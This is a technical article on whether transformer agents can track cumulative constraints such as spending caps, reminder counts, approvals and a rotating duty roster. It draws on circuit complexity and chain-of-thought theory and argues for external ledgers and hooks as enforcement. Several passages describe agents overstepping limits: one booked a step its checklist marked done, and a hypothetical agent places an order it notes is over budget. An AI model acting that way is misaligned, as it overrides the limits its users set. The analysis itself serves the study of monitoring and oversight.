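# Can transformer agents keep their own budgets, counts and commitments? State-tracking limits and the case for external state

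## What does it mean for an agent to keep a cumulative limit by itself?

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, functions that read an email, search a database, make a payment or delete a file. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the model chooses which tools to call and in what order until it judges the task finished. The models behind today's agents are mostly transformers, neural networks that take in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly produce the next one.

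People usually set conditions when they give an agent tools. Some conditions apply to each action separately, such as a rule against emailing anyone outside the company. Others, called cumulative constraints, depend on what the agent has already done. Under a spending cap, for example, whether the agent may make the next $40 payment depends on every payment before it. A maximum number of messages and a promise to ask before deleting anything are also cumulative constraints. These limits often exist only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. The model then has to rely on its own reading and reasoning to tell whether an action would break the limit, and refrain if it would. How difficult this is depends on how the agent runs.

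### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, first assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and writes either a final answer to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the request and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. The model never executes anything itself, so every payment and every deletion passes through the harness.

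A model's context is the text it can read when it chooses its next action. Codex sends the whole conversation with each request so that OpenAI's server doesn't have to store it between calls. The model therefore doesn't store a running total from one call to the next. It can use the total in its next decision only if the context states it or contains the records needed to recalculate it.

An agent might write a running total in its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models produce before they act. For example, it might write that it has spent $180 and $95, which leaves $225 of its $500. Since this reasoning consists of tokens, the model can read it back and build on it, but only while it stays in the context. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the API keeps earlier reasoning in the context by default for the company's newer models, but for many older ones it removes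 that reasoning once a new user message begins a new turn. If one of those older models wrote its tally only in its reasoning, the tally is then lost, although the receipts it was computed from remain.

An agent can also lose its receipts as its context grows. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. The current Claude models have a window of a million tokens, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls on a single request, and each result takes up room. When the conversation passes some threshold, the harness performs compaction, replacing older parts of the context with something shorter. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model itself writes the summary, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping tool outputs that look redundant. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only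 becomes clear later. It also recommends a lighter form that clears only old tool results, reasoning that an agent seldom needs to see a raw result twice.

That advice is sensible for a programming task but riskier for a spending cap, because the old tool results record the spending and the total is a sum over all of them. If the summary leaves out the total, nothing in the new context can restore it. In Codex, an outsider can't easily check whether the total survived. Bolin explains that its current compaction method replaces the old conversation with an encrypted item, which a developer cannot read.

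### Limits on the history

The full record of a run is its trajectory. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a sequence of triples, each containing what the agent observed, reasoned and did in one turn. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's policy as a test that accepts some trajectories and rejects others. Under that view, a single-action rule depends only on the proposed action, while a constraint is cumulative if the same action can be permitted after one history and forbidden after another. History includes what the agent has seen as well as what it has done, since approvals and revocations come from other people.

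A hard budget is the plainest case. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K} \mathrm{Cost}(a_t) \le B,$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $K$ is the last step and $B$ is the budget. The paper multiplies the score for the agent's answer by 1 if the inequality holds and by 0 if it fails, so an excellent answer that costs a cent too much earns nothing.

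Cumulative limits include more than sums. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tool use, sorts the constraints on agents into twelve categories, which include both limits that can be checked from a single call and limits that depend on what happened earlier. The call alone is enough to check that it includes certain parameters or that a parameter is a number. Checking a ceiling on total calls, or on calls to one tool, requires a count. Checking a rule that the agent must obtain authorisation before it opens certain data requires remembering whether the authorisation came.

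The authorisation rule shows why looking harder at a single action doesn't help. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, express it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time:

$$\square\, \forall a.\ \big(\mathrm{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\, \mathrm{approved}(a)\big)$$

This means that whenever the agent is about to destroy something, an approval for it must already exist. One of their recorded runs has four calls, which search a database, read a record, confirm the deletion and delete the record. The run passes because the confirmation comes before the deletion. Without the confirmation, the run fails, even though the delete call is identical.

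The permitted action may also be unknowable at the start. Tiffany and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. Nobody can fix the recipient and the amount in advance, because the agent learns both only when it reads the transaction history. A list of allowed tools would have to include the payment tool, and would then allow payments of any amount to any account.

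How hard a rule is to judge is separate from whether judging it requires a record of earlier actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule against emailing personal data to anyone off an approved list. Deciding whether a paragraph contains personal data may be hard, but with a fixed list, each email can be judged without reference to earlier ones. With cumulative limits, the arithmetic is usually trivial and the difficulty is in keeping the record. These limits also share a property that Ray takes from the theory of program monitoring: every violation has a bad prefix, an opening part of the run that no continuation can bring back within the limit. Once an agent limited to three reminders has sent a fourth, nothing it does later in the week can undo the violation.

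### An office assistant with five limits

Suppose a small firm gives an agent access to its email, payment account and shared files, and writes five limits into the instructions. The agent may spend at most $500 a day and send each customer at most three reminders. It must not delete anything without approval, and it must stop when someone revokes its access. It may take approvals only from whoever currently holds the duty slot, which is one of five slots that five managers keep swapping. Limits similar to the first four appear in the literature. Ray's running example is an email and payments assistant with a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

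| Limit | What the assistant has to know | What changes it | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 a day | today's total | each payment; midnight | total plus this payment is at most $500 |
| Three reminders per customer | one count for each customer | each reminder | this customer's count is below three |
| No deletion without approval | which items have a valid approval | each approval | this item is among them |
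| Stop on revocation | a single yes or no | the revocation notice | no notice has arrived |
| Approvals from the duty manager only | who sits in which of five slots | each swap | the sender holds the duty slot |

The limits differ more than the table suggests. The daily cap needs a clock, because the total returns to zero at midnight and a text transcript doesn't reliably show when midnight passed. Ray has a trusted clock outside the agent stamp each transfer with its day. The reminder limit needs a separate small count for each customer, and reminders to different customers are interleaved. Revocation needs the least storage of the five, a single bit, but the assistant may receive it only once, in the middle of a long email thread, and need it two hundred actions later. Approvals are limited in scope, so an approval to delete one draft doesn't cover the draft beside it. Kekatos and colleagues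 note that a precise version of the rule ties the approval to the specific object and to a window of time.

Tracking who holds the duty slot is harder than it looks, because a trade between two other slots can affect who holds it later. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva start in slots 1 to 5, and slot 1 is the duty slot. Three messages arrive in order: slots 1 and 2 trade holders, then slots 2 and 4, then slots 1 and 4. The first trade puts Ben on duty and Ana in slot 2. The second moves Ana to slot 4 and Dev to slot 2. The third puts Ana back on duty. An assistant that skipped the second message, which never mentions the duty slot, would conclude that Dev is on duty. It would then accept a deletion order from Dev and also break the approval rule, apparently believing that it had approval.

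Five managers can be arranged in only 120 ways, so storing the answer takes almost no memory. Tracking the swaps is difficult because their order affects the result, whereas payments add up to the same total in any order. Complexity theorists believe this difference puts the two problems in different circuit classes.

### Knowing, applying and complying

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, has a neat result about budgets. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show that a cumulative limit turns into a series of single-step checks as soon as the remaining budget is known. Leaving out their discount factor, which gives later costs a different weight, let $c_t \ge 0$ be the cost of step $t$, and let $\eta_t$ be what is left before that step:

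$$\eta_1 = B, \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \eta_t - c_t.$$

Then the run's total cost stays within $B$ exactly when $c_t \le \eta_t$ at every step. The budget remaining at the end is $B$ minus the sum of all costs, so the run is within budget if and only if that remainder is at least zero. No cost is negative, so the remainder never rises. If it is at least zero at the end, it was at least zero at every earlier step.

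The condition on negative costs matters in practice. If the assistant pays out $450 and then $120, and a supplier later refunds $100, the day's total ends at $470 but was $570 before the refund. That breaks the limit if the firm meant it to apply at every moment, but not if it meant only the total at closing time. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the stricter reading and proves how much an agent loses if it has no record of past costs. For example, an assistant that doesn't know its total can approve every $300 order and overspend on the second, or refuse them all and get nothing done. *Sauté RL* (2022) deals with this by adding the remaining budget to what the agent observes.

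In that setting, somebody else does the subtraction. A language model that keeps its own limit also has to do the subtraction itself, which suggests splitting self-enforcement into three tasks.

Knowing the state means working out the current situation from the sequence of updates. Computer scientists call this state tracking. The assistant has to work out that $470 has been spent today, that this customer has been sent two reminders, and that Ana is on duty.

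Applying the limit means using that state to check the next action. With $470 spent, a $28 order fits, but $4 of shipping would put it over the limit, so the assistant has to include shipping in the total. The assistant can also have an accurate record that Ana approved deleting "the March drafts" and still misjudge whether a file named as the final March report is one of them.

To comply with the limit, an agent has to act on its conclusion. An assistant could write in its chain of thought that the order would bring the total to $502, which is over the limit, remark that the customer is waiting, and still place the order.

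These failures look the same in the payment log because each leaves a total above $500, but they need different fixes. Putting a correct running total in the context helps an assistant that had lost count, but not one that had the right count and exceeded the limit anyway.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) describes an agent working on a project whose instructions allow each step only once, unless the user explicitly orders it again. The user mentions a finished step and attaches a new work-order number, but doesn't order the step redone. An accurate checklist in the agent's context marks the step as done. The agent answers that it is "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", and books the step a second time. Since the agent cited the checklist entry, ignorance of the state can't explain the error. The reply alone doesn't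 show whether the model misapplied the rule, perhaps by taking the new number for a fresh order, or applied it correctly and went ahead regardless.

The split between knowing, applying and complying also affects how to read experiments. A study that displays the remaining budget at every step can test only applying and complying, because the model doesn't have to track the budget itself. Lin and colleagues, for instance, replay a recorded run up to some turn, append a summary of the cumulative usage, and ask the model how much more it will need. This tests forecasting from a given total, so the results are little evidence of whether the model could have kept the total itself. Some products also supply the total. For two of Anthropic's models, the API inserts a line after each tool call with the tokens used and the tokens left, so the model reads a count that software maintains. Conversely,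 a quiz that asks a model how much it has spent tests knowing, but not applying or complying.

Software can enforce a limit as well as keep the count. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes the instruction files that users write as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action whatever the model decides, it recommends a hook, which is a check that runs before the tool call. A limit written only in the instruction file is self-enforced, because nothing outside the model can block the action. A hook that looks up a spending ledger and rejects the payment is one simple type of monitor, and the ledger is external state, a record that ordinary software holds and updates outside the context. The distinction depends on what updates the record and what can block an action, not on where the file is stored. Anthropic describes a Claude agent playing Pokémon that kept tallies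 over thousands of steps in notes stored outside its context. Those notes survive compaction, but the model decides what to write in them and whether to act on them, so a budget kept that way is still self-enforced.

The firm with the office assistant therefore needs to find out how reliably a model can keep the five limits from its instructions alone, over a run long enough for the morning's receipts to have left the context. It also needs to find out what it should move out of the model: the ledger, the comparison with the limit, or the power to refuse a payment.

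## What can a transformer track in a single forward pass?

A transformer produces each token with one forward pass, a single run of the context through its layers. If the office assistant makes a tool call without writing out its reasoning first, the pass that picks the call has to find the relevant records, work out the current state and compare it with the limit. Under an assumption from complexity theory that most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no transformer can follow the duty slot through arbitrarily long logs in one pass. This result doesn't rule out tracking the other four limits in one pass.

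Each layer of a transformer computes a token's new representation from what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. Information therefore travels at most as many steps as the model has layers, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*. A longer log gives the model more to process in parallel but no more sequential steps, so the model doesn't update a tally line by line as it reads.

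### Shallow circuits and deeper ones

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If all the gates at one level work at the same time, depth measures how long the computation takes. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists study families with one circuit for each input length $n$ and ask how size and depth grow with $n$.

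TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Constant depth means that the same depth limit, say 12, holds for every input length $n$. Polynomial size means that the number of gates stays below $n^k$ for some fixed $k$. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and AND, OR and majority gates can read any number of inputs. If some of its inputs are constants, a majority gate can also act as a threshold gate, which tests whether at least $t$ of the remaining inputs are 1.

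NC1 circuits can be deeper than TC0 circuits, with depth growing in proportion to $\log n$, but each gate reads at most two inputs. Merging 1,024 bits two at a time takes 10 levels, and merging a million takes 20. NC1 contains TC0 because two-input gates can count $n$ bits in depth proportional to $\log n$, so replacing every majority gate with such a counter turns constant depth into logarithmic depth. No one has proved whether NC1 also contains problems outside TC0.

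### Why one pass is a shallow circuit

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a TC0 circuit family can compute a transformer's forward pass. The theorem covers transformers with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision, meaning that each number inside the model has at most $c \log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of input tokens and $c$ is a constant.

Because precision is limited to $c \log_2 n$ bits, each number has at most $n^c$ possible values. A circuit can therefore hold a complete table of answers for any operation on one or two such numbers and still have polynomial size and constant depth. These tables handle the multiplications, exponentials and divisions inside a layer. The remaining operation is attention, in which the model gives every earlier token a weight and adds up the weighted values. TC0 circuits can add these $n$ numbers in constant depth.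 Each layer therefore becomes a constant-depth circuit, copied side by side for every token, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth constant.

Real models have a fixed number of bits per number, often 16, whereas $\log_2 n$ is about 20 for a context of a million tokens. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prefer logarithmic precision because a model with fixed precision can't give each of $n$ tokens an equal attention weight of $1/n$ when $n$ is large enough. With fixed precision, He and colleagues replace TC0 with AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. AC0 circuits can't tell whether a long string has an odd or even number of ones. The positive results that follow therefore assume logarithmic precision.

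### Adding, counting and looking up

A single threshold gate can check a spending cap. Write each payment in binary, and let $x_{ij}$ be the bit of payment $i$ that is worth $2^j$. The payments exceed the cap $B$ when

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} 2^{j}\, x_{ij} > B.$$

The circuit makes a bit worth 4 count four times by running four copies of its wire into the gate. Payments of $3, $5 and $6 then send 14 ones into the gate. If the gate outputs 1 when it receives 13 or more ones, it detects a breach of a $12 cap. This is wasteful, since a 16-bit amount in cents needs up to 32,768 copies of one wire. But an amount of $c \log_2 n$ bits needs at most $n^c$ copies of any wire, which is polynomial in $n$.

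A transformer can do the same sum by averaging. One attention head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens, where each payment token carries its amount in cents and all the others carry zero. The head outputs the total divided by $n$. A second head, averaging a 1 on the first token and zeros elsewhere, outputs $1/n$. The next layer then checks whether the first output is larger than $B$ times the second. The margin for one cent shrinks as the log grows, so the precision has to grow too. In the common FP16 format, numbers near 50,000 are spaced 32 apart, so a model that stored a $500 total in cents as a single number would round it to the nearest 32 cents. To keep the total exact to the cent, the model would have to spread it over several numbers.

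Counting reminders works the same way, except that the head attends only to reminders sent to the customer in question. Parity is also in TC0. Merrill and colleagues illustrate it with a light switch, which is on after an odd number of flips. A circuit can use one threshold gate for each possible count and then check whether, for some odd $k$, there were at least $k$ flips but not $k+1$.

Approvals need a lookup instead of a sum. If managers can withdraw an approval, what matters is the latest entry about the item. Let $m_i$ be 1 if entry $i$ concerns the item, and $v_i$ be 1 if that entry grants approval. The approval is valid when

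$$\bigvee_{i}\Big(v_i \wedge m_i \wedge \bigwedge_{j>i} \neg m_j\Big)$$

is true. In words, some entry about this item grants approval and no later entry mentions the item. The circuit has constant depth and about $n^2$ connections. Revocation of the assistant's access is the same lookup with a single item.

### Five managers trading slots

A lookup doesn't settle who holds the duty slot. Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva again start in slots 1 to 5, with slot 1 on duty, and this time four messages arrive:

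| Message | Slot 1 (duty) | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva |
| Slots 1 and 2 trade | Ben | Ana | Chloe | Dev | Eva |
| Slots 2 and 3 trade | Ben | Chloe | Ana | Dev | Eva |
| Slots 3 and 5 trade | Ben | Chloe | Eva | Dev | Ana |
| Slots 1 and 5 trade | Ana | Chloe | Eva | Dev | Ben |

The last message about slot 1 shows only that its new holder came from slot 5. To identify that person, the assistant has to find the previous message about slot 5, which points to slot 3, then the one about slot 3, which points to slot 2, and so on back to Ana. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before. If the trades are random, two in five of them involve whichever slot the assistant is tracing, so the number of lookups grows with the length of the log. A model with a fixed number of layers can't trace the holder this way once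 the log is long enough.

Grouping the messages is much faster. The first two trades together move the holder of slot 2 to slot 1, the holder of slot 3 to slot 2, and the holder of slot 1 to slot 3. The last two move the holder of slot 3 to slot 1, of slot 5 to slot 3, and of slot 1 to slot 5. A circuit can work out both pairs at the same time and then combine them, which again puts Ana on duty. The pairs must be combined in order, because applying the last two trades first would leave Ben on duty. For 1,024 trades, this method takes 10 rounds of merging, and each merge needs only a fixed table for the 120 possible arrangements. The problem is therefore in NC1, but this method doesn't show that it is in TC0, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of trades.

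### Barrington's theorem

The 120 rearrangements of five items, together with the rule for combining them, form the group $S_5$. The word problem of $S_5$ is to compute the product of a sequence of its elements. David Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is NC1-complete, meaning it is in NC1 and a very simple translation turns every other problem in NC1 into an instance of it. A shallow circuit for the word problem would therefore give shallow circuits for all of NC1.

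His proof builds logic gates out of rearrangements. A sequence that leaves everyone in place stands for 0, and a sequence that moves all five managers round in one cycle stands for 1. To compute the AND of two inputs, take the sequences $a$ and $b$ that represent them, and perform $a$, then $b$, then $a$ in reverse, then $b$ in reverse:

$$a\, b\, a^{-1} b^{-1}.$$

If either input is 0, its sequence does nothing and the other sequence cancels itself, so everyone ends up where they started. If both are 1, the result can be another full cycle. For example, if $a$ moves people through the slots in the order 1→2→3→4→5→1 and $b$ moves them 1→3→5→4→2→1, the four steps together move them 1→3→2→5→4→1. Appending a fixed cycle that cancels the cycle representing 1 computes NOT. Relabelling the slots turns any full cycle into any other, so one gate's output can feed into the next.

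Each level of AND gates makes the sequence about four times as long, so a circuit of depth $c \log_2 n$ becomes a sequence of roughly $4^{c \log_2 n} = n^{2c}$ rearrangements, which is polynomial in $n$. Each full cycle breaks down into four ordinary trades, so the whole computation can be written as a log of messages between managers. A full cycle always changes who is on duty, so the assistant could tell the circuit's answer from whether Ana is still on duty.

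If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can correctly name the duty manager in one pass for every log of every length. If one could, its TC0 circuits would solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Each such transformer must fail at infinitely many lengths, because the circuits could use a lookup table to correct errors at finitely many lengths. A fixed number of extra passes doesn't help, but written reasoning that grows with the log can overcome this limit. Merrill and colleagues show that the same limit applies to following a chess game from the start and end square of each move, and to evaluating Python code that swaps variables.

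Barrington's theorem covers every finite group that isn't solvable. A group is solvable if it breaks down in stages into parts where order doesn't matter. In such a group, nesting the four-step trick a few times always leaves everyone in place, so the construction fails, and the word problem is in TC0. The 24 rearrangements of four items form a solvable group, so the theoretical obstacle would disappear if the firm rotated only four managers.

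### Is the assumption still unproved?

Whether TC0 equals NC1 appears to be still open in early December 2026, though complexity theory moved fast late in the year. The most recent explicit statement that it is open is in *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of research problems checked on 10 August 2026. The entry also describes a short route to proving that the classes differ. A threshold circuit of depth $d$ needs at least $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires to compute the parity of $n$ bits, with $c$ about 2.41. A bound of the same shape for an NC1-complete problem, holding for every $c$ above 1, would separate the two classes.

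In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems. This separation isn't among the highlights that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow picks out in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a result about circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of handling bits. That doesn't settle the question. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof doesn't establish the direct counterpart for ordinary circuits, and that even this counterpart would concern depth $(\log n)^2$, which is more than NC1 allows.

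The lack of an announcement elsewhere is weaker evidence that TC0 ≠ NC1 is still unproven. ECCC's list of complexity preprints, *All reports in year 2026* (2026), runs to 21 November, and none of its 48 most recent reports announces a separation of the two classes in its title or opening lines. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* described P versus NP as open on 3 December, but someone could prove TC0 ≠ NC1 without settling that question.

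Wide belief in a conjecture is also less reassuring than it was. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the argument against tracking the duty slot in one pass would fail.

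### The five limits

| Limit | Formal problem | Can one pass express it at every length? |
|---|---|---|
| $500 a day | Threshold sum over today's payments | Yes, if the log dates each payment |
| Three reminders per customer | Count for one key, compared with 3 | Yes |
| No deletion without approval | Latest-value lookup for the item | Yes |
| Stop on revocation | Latest-value lookup with a single key | Yes |
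| Approvals from the duty manager only | Permutation product in $S_5$ | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

Each "yes" means that suitable weights exist in the idealised model, though training may not find them. A "yes" also assumes that the records are still in the context and that the model can recognise them, for instance by telling an approval from a friendly reply. The lookups need an attention head that puts nearly all its attention weight on the newest matching entry, which requires sharper attention as the number of similar entries grows.

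Barrington's theorem therefore can't explain why an agent overspends during a long run, even though a running total could take far more values than the 120 arrangements of the managers.

### Short logs and lucky guesses

The "no" in the last row is also limited to a fixed model reading logs that grow without limit, so it doesn't restrict what a model can do at any particular length. The merging method needs only 10 rounds for about a thousand trades, so a model with a few dozen layers could have enough depth for any roster log a small firm would produce.

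He and colleagues trained small transformers on $A_5$, the 60 rearrangements of five items that take an even number of swaps, which is also an NC1-complete case. During training, the models received the correct running product at every position. Without written reasoning, a model with two layers tracked about 8 rearrangements, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110, however long the input was. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadrupled the number tracked, much less than with ideal merging, where each extra layer could double it.

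The bound is also a worst-case result. One wrong answer on one strange log is enough to satisfy it, and a model could be right on nearly everything else. Suppose each message trades two slots at random. An assistant that ignores the log and always answers "Ana" is correct after $t$ trades with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{4}{5}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^t,$$

which is 30% after three trades and barely above 20% after ten. Real managers, however, often trade for a day and then trade back. In an office like that, the same lazy answer could be right most of the time.

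To deal with this, He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on inputs drawn from a given distribution. For circuits $C$ of depth at most $d$ and size at most $n^s$, with random bits $r$, the ceiling is

$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C}\ \Pr_{x,r}\big[C(x,r) = y(x)\big],$$

where $y(x)$ is the correct answer to input $x$. A task can be impossible for shallow circuits in the worst case and still have a ceiling close to 1. On random sequences from $A_5$, though, the ceiling is 1/60 plus an amount that vanishes faster than any fixed power of $1/n$. A shallow circuit does essentially no better than picking one of the 60 answers blindly.

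For $A_5$, random logs are hard if any logs are, because any log can be disguised as a random one. Between each pair of neighbouring rearrangements, someone can insert a random rearrangement followed by its reverse, then combine each with the neighbour beside it. The log now looks random but has the same product. A circuit that was usually right on random logs could therefore solve a hard log by processing many disguised copies and taking the majority answer. A 2013 result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, which He and colleagues use, lowers a shallow circuit's success rate on random logs to that of guessing. This result still assumes TC0 ≠ NC1, since a shallow circuit could otherwise solve every case.

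When all 120 rearrangements are possible, a shallow circuit can do slightly better than random guessing at the final arrangement. It can count the trades to tell whether that arrangement is even or odd, which rules out half of the possibilities and improves the odds of a correct guess from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60. This doesn't help it guess who is on duty, because each manager is on duty in the same number of even arrangements as odd ones, so the odds of guessing the duty manager stay at 1 in 5.

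Without written reasoning, the trained models behaved as if they could count but do little else. On sequences of 128 elements, they were fully accurate at addition modulo 60, which works like minutes on a clock, but at chance on $A_5$. On a third group, which is solvable and also has 60 elements, they reached only 25%. Counting narrows the answer in that group to four possibilities, and the models apparently guessed among them. Theory allows a perfect score on this group, but training didn't produce a circuit for choosing among the four.

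Larger models did worse than the TC0 bound requires. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models (open-weight language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters) the $A_5$ problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. The prompt listed what each rotation does to each orientation. The models never scored above 3% when they had to answer without reasoning first, even with only four rotations. The bound can't explain that, because a small table of partial results is enough to solve a four-step problem. The models did just as badly on addition modulo 60, which the small transformers had mastered at 128 steps.

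## Do written reasoning or recurrent architectures remove the limit?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps per pass and can't follow the duty slot through ever longer logs. The model can add steps by writing intermediate results and reading them back, or its designers can build a step-by-step update into the network. Written reasoning and some recurrent designs remove the theoretical limit, but neither approach guarantees that a trained model will track the state correctly.

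### One line for each swap

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. A regular language is the set of input sequences that some automaton accepts. The duty roster is an automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement of the five managers, and 10 possible inputs, one for each pair of slots that can trade. The logs that end with Ana on duty form a regular language, because the automaton can accept exactly those that end with her in slot 1.

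Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that for every regular language some transformer gives the right answer at every input length $n$, provided it may take $n+1$ written steps first. It writes the automaton's state after each input and then the verdict. For the roster, that means one line per swap:

| Message | Line the assistant writes (slots 1 to 5) |
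|---|---|
| Start | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Eva |
| Slots 1 and 3 trade | Chloe, Ben, Ana, Dev, Eva |
| Slots 3 and 4 trade | Chloe, Ben, Dev, Ana, Eva |
| Slots 2 and 5 trade | Chloe, Eva, Dev, Ana, Ben |
| Slots 1 and 5 trade | Ben, Eva, Dev, Ana, Chloe |

The assistant needs only the previous line and the latest message to write the last line. A table with 120 × 10 = 1,200 entries covers every case, and a single layer can store it. Each line takes the same number of sequential lookups, however long the log gets.

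The harder part of the proof is finding the right message. While writing line 37, the model has to attend to message 37 among thousands, and attention has no built-in counter. Merrill and Sabharwal get one from averaging. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a start marker and the $j$ lines so far, counting 1 for the marker and 0 for each line, outputs a fraction that depends only on $j$. The same trick numbers the messages. The model then turns each number $x$ into a vector of length 1:

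$$\phi(x) = \frac{(x,\,1,\,-x,\,-1)}{\sqrt{2x^2+2}}.$$

The dot product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(y)$ is 1 when $x = y$ and smaller otherwise, so the query from line 37 matches message 37 better than any other. The proof assumes that attention puts all its weight on the best match and that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the total length.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, obtained a similar result with a constant number of bits per number, which is closer to real hardware. With $T$ written steps, a constant-depth transformer can compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can, though its internal vectors have to widen slightly as the input grows. For $S_5$, a number of steps proportional to $n$ is enough, but $\log n$ growth is not, because a shallow circuit can already do anything the transformer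 can do with so few steps. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows only $V^{c\log_2 n} = n^{c\log_2 V}$ different texts of length $c\log_2 n$, and a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one that the model would have written.

### The agent loop as a recurrence

Tracking a state means repeating one update, $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the latest input and $s_t$ is the new state. This kind of computation is called a recurrence. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) point out that chain of thought is a loop that produces one token per iteration. An agent extends this loop over its whole run, because each pass through the model starts from the bottom layer with the earlier actions and results in context.

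A transcript of actions records the inputs $x_t$, not the state $s_t$. That is enough for the spending cap, since a single pass can in principle add up the payments. It isn't enough for the roster, because if the assistant has written two hundred emails but no roster line, the next pass still has to combine all the swaps at once. To benefit from the loop, the assistant has to write down who sits where at least every few swaps.

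Four things have to go right for this to work, and the theorem takes some of them for granted.

| Condition | In Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the state | The chosen weights write it after every input | The model may or may not write it |
| The state stays in the context | Assumed: each step can attend to all earlier tokens | Compaction, or removal of old reasoning, may delete it |
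| The model can find it again | The state is always the newest token, and attention to the inputs is exact | The newest line about a customer may lie hundreds of entries back |
| The model reads it correctly | Assumed: each input is one token with one fixed effect | A swap may be half a sentence in an email thread |

The third condition is easy to meet in the theorem because the whole state fits into one token, as each of the 120 arrangements of the managers does. Reminder counts for 100 customers can take $4^{100}$ combinations, too many for one token, so the assistant has to record them one customer at a time and look up the latest entry when needed. Merrill and Sabharwal cover this case with a second theorem, in which a transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer with a memory tape. The transformer writes one token per step of the machine, recording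 only what changed on the tape, and finds the contents of a cell by searching for its latest change. If the number of steps may be any polynomial in $n$, such transformers solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), describes keeping the state in generated tokens as the typical method behind such results.

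A model can also fail to use state that it has written down and that is still in its input. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, asked Google's Gemini 3 Thinking to pick a number from 1 to 100 and answer their guesses with "higher" or "lower". The model chose 42 in its reasoning. It correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60, but then also answered "lower" to a guess of 42. According to Mozer and colleagues, the chosen number was still among the tokens the model received.

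### When written reasoning stops generalising

Merrill and Sabharwal note that these theorems don't show that training finds suitable weights. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model trained on short chains of thought stays correct on longer ones, a problem called length generalisation.

Kraus and colleagues use C-RASP, a small programming language whose main operation counts the earlier positions that meet some condition and compares the counts. Earlier work had proved that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on any task C-RASP can express, and trained transformers have mostly done the same. Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program can write the chain of thought for a yes-or-no problem, then the problem is in TC0. So with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings,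 the guarantee doesn't cover problems outside TC0, which written reasoning was supposed to bring within reach. If TC0 differs from NC1, the idealised learner can't reliably extend a roster log to all longer lengths, even though the right weights exist. A real training run may do better or worse than this learner, so the result explains why length generalisation is hard but doesn't determine the length at which a given model fails.

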